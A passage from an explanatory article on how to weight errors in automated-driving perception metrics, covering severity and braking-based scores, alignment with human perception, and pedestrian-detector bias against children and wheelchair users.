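This is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four. A pedestrian within about five or six metres always gets the maximum. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians, the models use the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, they give a severity of 0.50 for a pedestrian aged 8, 0.64 at 40 and 0.74 at 80, because older people are more easily injured. A missed child would then count for less than a missed pensioner, whereas the European expert group gave extra caution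 around children as an example of fair treatment.

The most serious miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one. The overall score combines the object and lane scores so that the worse one dominates, with a further penalty if a missed object lies in a lane the system has misplaced. The object score does not penalize phantom objects, so a detector that reported an obstacle everywhere could get a perfect object score.

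Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accidents, using artificial sensor errors instead of a real detector. F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, averaged 0.974 for objects, while the safety score averaged 0.552. In one scene, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as an undetected car approached from the left, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. These results show that F1 can stay high despite a fatal error. But the researchers picked scenes that end in a crash, so the average gap doesn't show how often the two scores would diverge in normal driving.

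### Scoring by braking effort

The 2026 measures by Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it, and a phantom object by the speed lost in braking for it. The table gives the totals for cars on nuScenes. The last column shows which system does best, given how many metres per second of needless slowing are judged as bad as one metre per second squared of braking demand from a miss.

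| System | Total for missed cars (m/s²) | Total for phantom cars (m/s) | Best if the weight on misses is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 9,766 | 4,723 | below 23 |
| CenterPoint | 8,247 | 39,955 | 23 to 29 |
| AB3DMOT | 7,550 | 60,242 | above 29 |

Any of the three systems can come first, depending on how misses are weighted against false alarms, and physics can't determine that weight. The totals also depend on the confidence threshold. Kaul and colleagues reported every detection with a confidence above 0.1, which gives each system a different balance of misses and false alarms. A fairer comparison would first adjust each system's threshold to the chosen weight. Since most of the missed cars graded as critical were outside the vehicle's path, the researchers recommend using the measures to find errors to investigate, not to certify that a system is safe.

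### Where the weights come from

| Score | Source of the weights | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Philion and colleagues | Recorded paths of cars | Compared sets of errors afterwards |
| Volk and colleagues | Safe-distance rules and the researchers' own factors | None |
| Gamerdinger and colleagues | Accident statistics and the researchers' own constants | None |
| Kaul and colleagues | Physics and driving guidelines | None |

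None of the four research teams took its weights from the public. Philion and colleagues came closest, but they only asked people to check a score the team had already built. Physics and accident statistics can be used to predict a collision and its injuries, but not to decide how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one injury.

People's answers could replace the researchers' numbers without changing the rest of the calculation. For the score by Volk and colleagues, for example, a survey could ask how bad a death is compared with a serious injury, a minor injury and a harmless bump. Someone who thought a death was 1,000 times as bad as a bump would find the score's current factors far too close together. For the score to reflect harm, it would also have to add up harms instead of taking only the worst, and include the harm from false alarms.

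The scores also need testing against crashes. The safety-aligned detection study at least compared its score with simulated collision rates, which none of these four teams did.

### Agreement with what people see

Another kind of test compares a system's output with human perception. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses 900 images to test whether models recognise ten kinds of mammal, including humans, when people do and decline to answer when people would. For each of 200 images that the researchers had cropped or corrupted, 134 people chose one of the ten mammals or an option for "none" or "unrecognisable". If 60% of people see a bear in a dark picture and 40% can't tell, the ideal model gives the same percentages.

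The researchers measure the gap with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They chose it because it should notice how a model spreads its doubt over the wrong answers. When everyone agrees on the answer, however, the standard formula

h = √(1 − Σ_i √(p_i q_i))

depends only on the probability q that the model gives to that answer. If everyone sees a person and two models each say 70% person, both have a distance of 0.40, even if one gives the other 30% to "vehicle" and the other gives it to "road", which is far more dangerous.

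A model can match human perception and still make the errors people consider worst. It can also reduce harm by seeing better than people do. For example, a model might detect a pedestrian on an unlit road whom most people couldn't make out in the picture. VisAlign counts a confident detection as a departure from human perception, even though it could prevent a collision.

Lee and colleagues also calculate a reliability score that gives 1 point for a correct response, 0 for an unnecessary refusal and −c for a wrong answer. They test values of 0, 450 and 900 for c but leave the choice to users. Since c is the same for every wrong answer, mistaking a human for a bear is penalised no more than mistaking a zebra for one. A cost matrix could replace c, but VisAlign's 134 answers per image wouldn't help to fill it in, because they record what people saw, not how much each mistake would matter.

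### Who gets missed

Even when errors are weighted suitably, an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs and compared how many people from each group the detectors missed.

| Group | Average share missed |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% |
| Children | 43.9% |
| Men | 20.3% |
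| Women | 21.5% |
| People with light skin | 30.2% |
| People with dark skin | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already found that all 24 leading detectors of an earlier generation missed children more often. Children fill fewer pixels, which probably explains part of the gap. More accurate detectors did not close the gap. PRNet, the least accurate on adults, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, or about 1.4 times the adult rate. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, or about five times the adult rate.

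The results for skin tone are mixed. The average difference was not significant, and three general-purpose detectors missed people with light skin slightly more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found precision 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in poor light. In the paper's own study of 194,909 pedestrians, detectors missed people more often when they were seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Hidden legs also caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. These are all research detectors, so their miss rates may not apply to the cars now on the road.

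There is much less evidence on disability. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in common driving datasets and found that wheelchair users, like children, were extremely rare. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022) describes a simulation by Treviranus in which driving models would run over someone who pushes a wheelchair backwards. After she added pictures of wheelchair users to the training data, the models failed with higher confidence. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, published a test dataset of volunteers using wheelchairs, canes and walkers, which makes such failures easier to measure.

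Children were only 591 of the 20,115 people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, so they barely affect an average. At the rates in the table, the detectors miss 24.3% of people overall. Suppose an update lowers the miss rate for adults by one percentage point but raises it for children by 20 points, to 64%. The overall miss rate falls to 24.0%. If every missed person counts equally and false alarms don't change, the average weighted error falls too, and the update looks like an improvement.

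A team should report the average cost separately for each group, with the number of people each average is based on. It can then require that no group's risk rises. Giving children a higher cost in the matrix would not be enough by itself, because a network whose only class is "person" can't apply a separate cost to children in use. The team could still apply one in training or testing, where labels show who is a child.

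### Checks before use

Rare cases need their own test, because a random sample contains too few of them. If a system misses none of 300 wheelchair users, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit when there are no misses is 3 divided by the number of cases). The problem is worse when misses count as much more harmful than false alarms. If a false alarm scores 1 and a miss scores 1,000, two extra misses in a test of 10,000 images raise the average harm score by 0.2, as much as 2,000 extra false alarms would. The team should collect rare cases deliberately, then weight them by how often they occur when calculating the overall score.

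An evaluation should also repeat the tests in every condition in which the system will operate. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average share of adults missed rose from 19% by day to 38% at night, and the share of children from 41% to 63%. The exact size of the increase for children is uncertain because the percentages imply a sample of only 71 children at night. Women were missed about as often as men by day but significantly more often at night. The study had too few photographs of fog or snow to test either condition.

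All four driving scores are open-loop tests, which compare detections with the truth without letting the system drive. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator or on a track, and each error changes what the camera records next. The car may correct a mistake before it causes harm, or brake for an object that isn't there and get hit from behind. The team can apply people's valuations directly to the resulting collisions and needless stops instead of estimating what each error would have led to. Philion and colleagues warn that simulators give biased estimates and that road tests are hard to repeat, so a team needs both open-loop and closed-loop tests. If the two kinds of test rank two systems differently, the error penalties probably rest on a poor forecast of the consequences.

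Finally, the team should ask the people whose judgements it used whether they accept the resulting errors. This would have exposed the German survey's reversal, in which higher ratings led to more missed people. Participants should see what happens after each error, since the workers who judged PKL had trouble understanding marked boxes. The team should also ask some new people, in case the original participants defend their earlier answers.

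Group averages aren't enough for this test either, because people who use the same mobility aid often disagree. In *Passable for Whom?* (2026), 135 people who use mobility aids looked at pictures of obstacles on a pavement and judged whether they could get past them. At least 80% of the users of the same aid agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of picture and aid, so one wheelchair user on a panel can't represent all wheelchair users.

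If people reject the errors, the cause may be the costs or the network. To find out which, the team can show them the same network's results at several thresholds, without saying which threshold came from their ratings. If most people prefer a different threshold, the survey probably measured their costs badly. If they reject every threshold, changing the costs won't help, and the system needs a better network or better sensors before anyone uses it.
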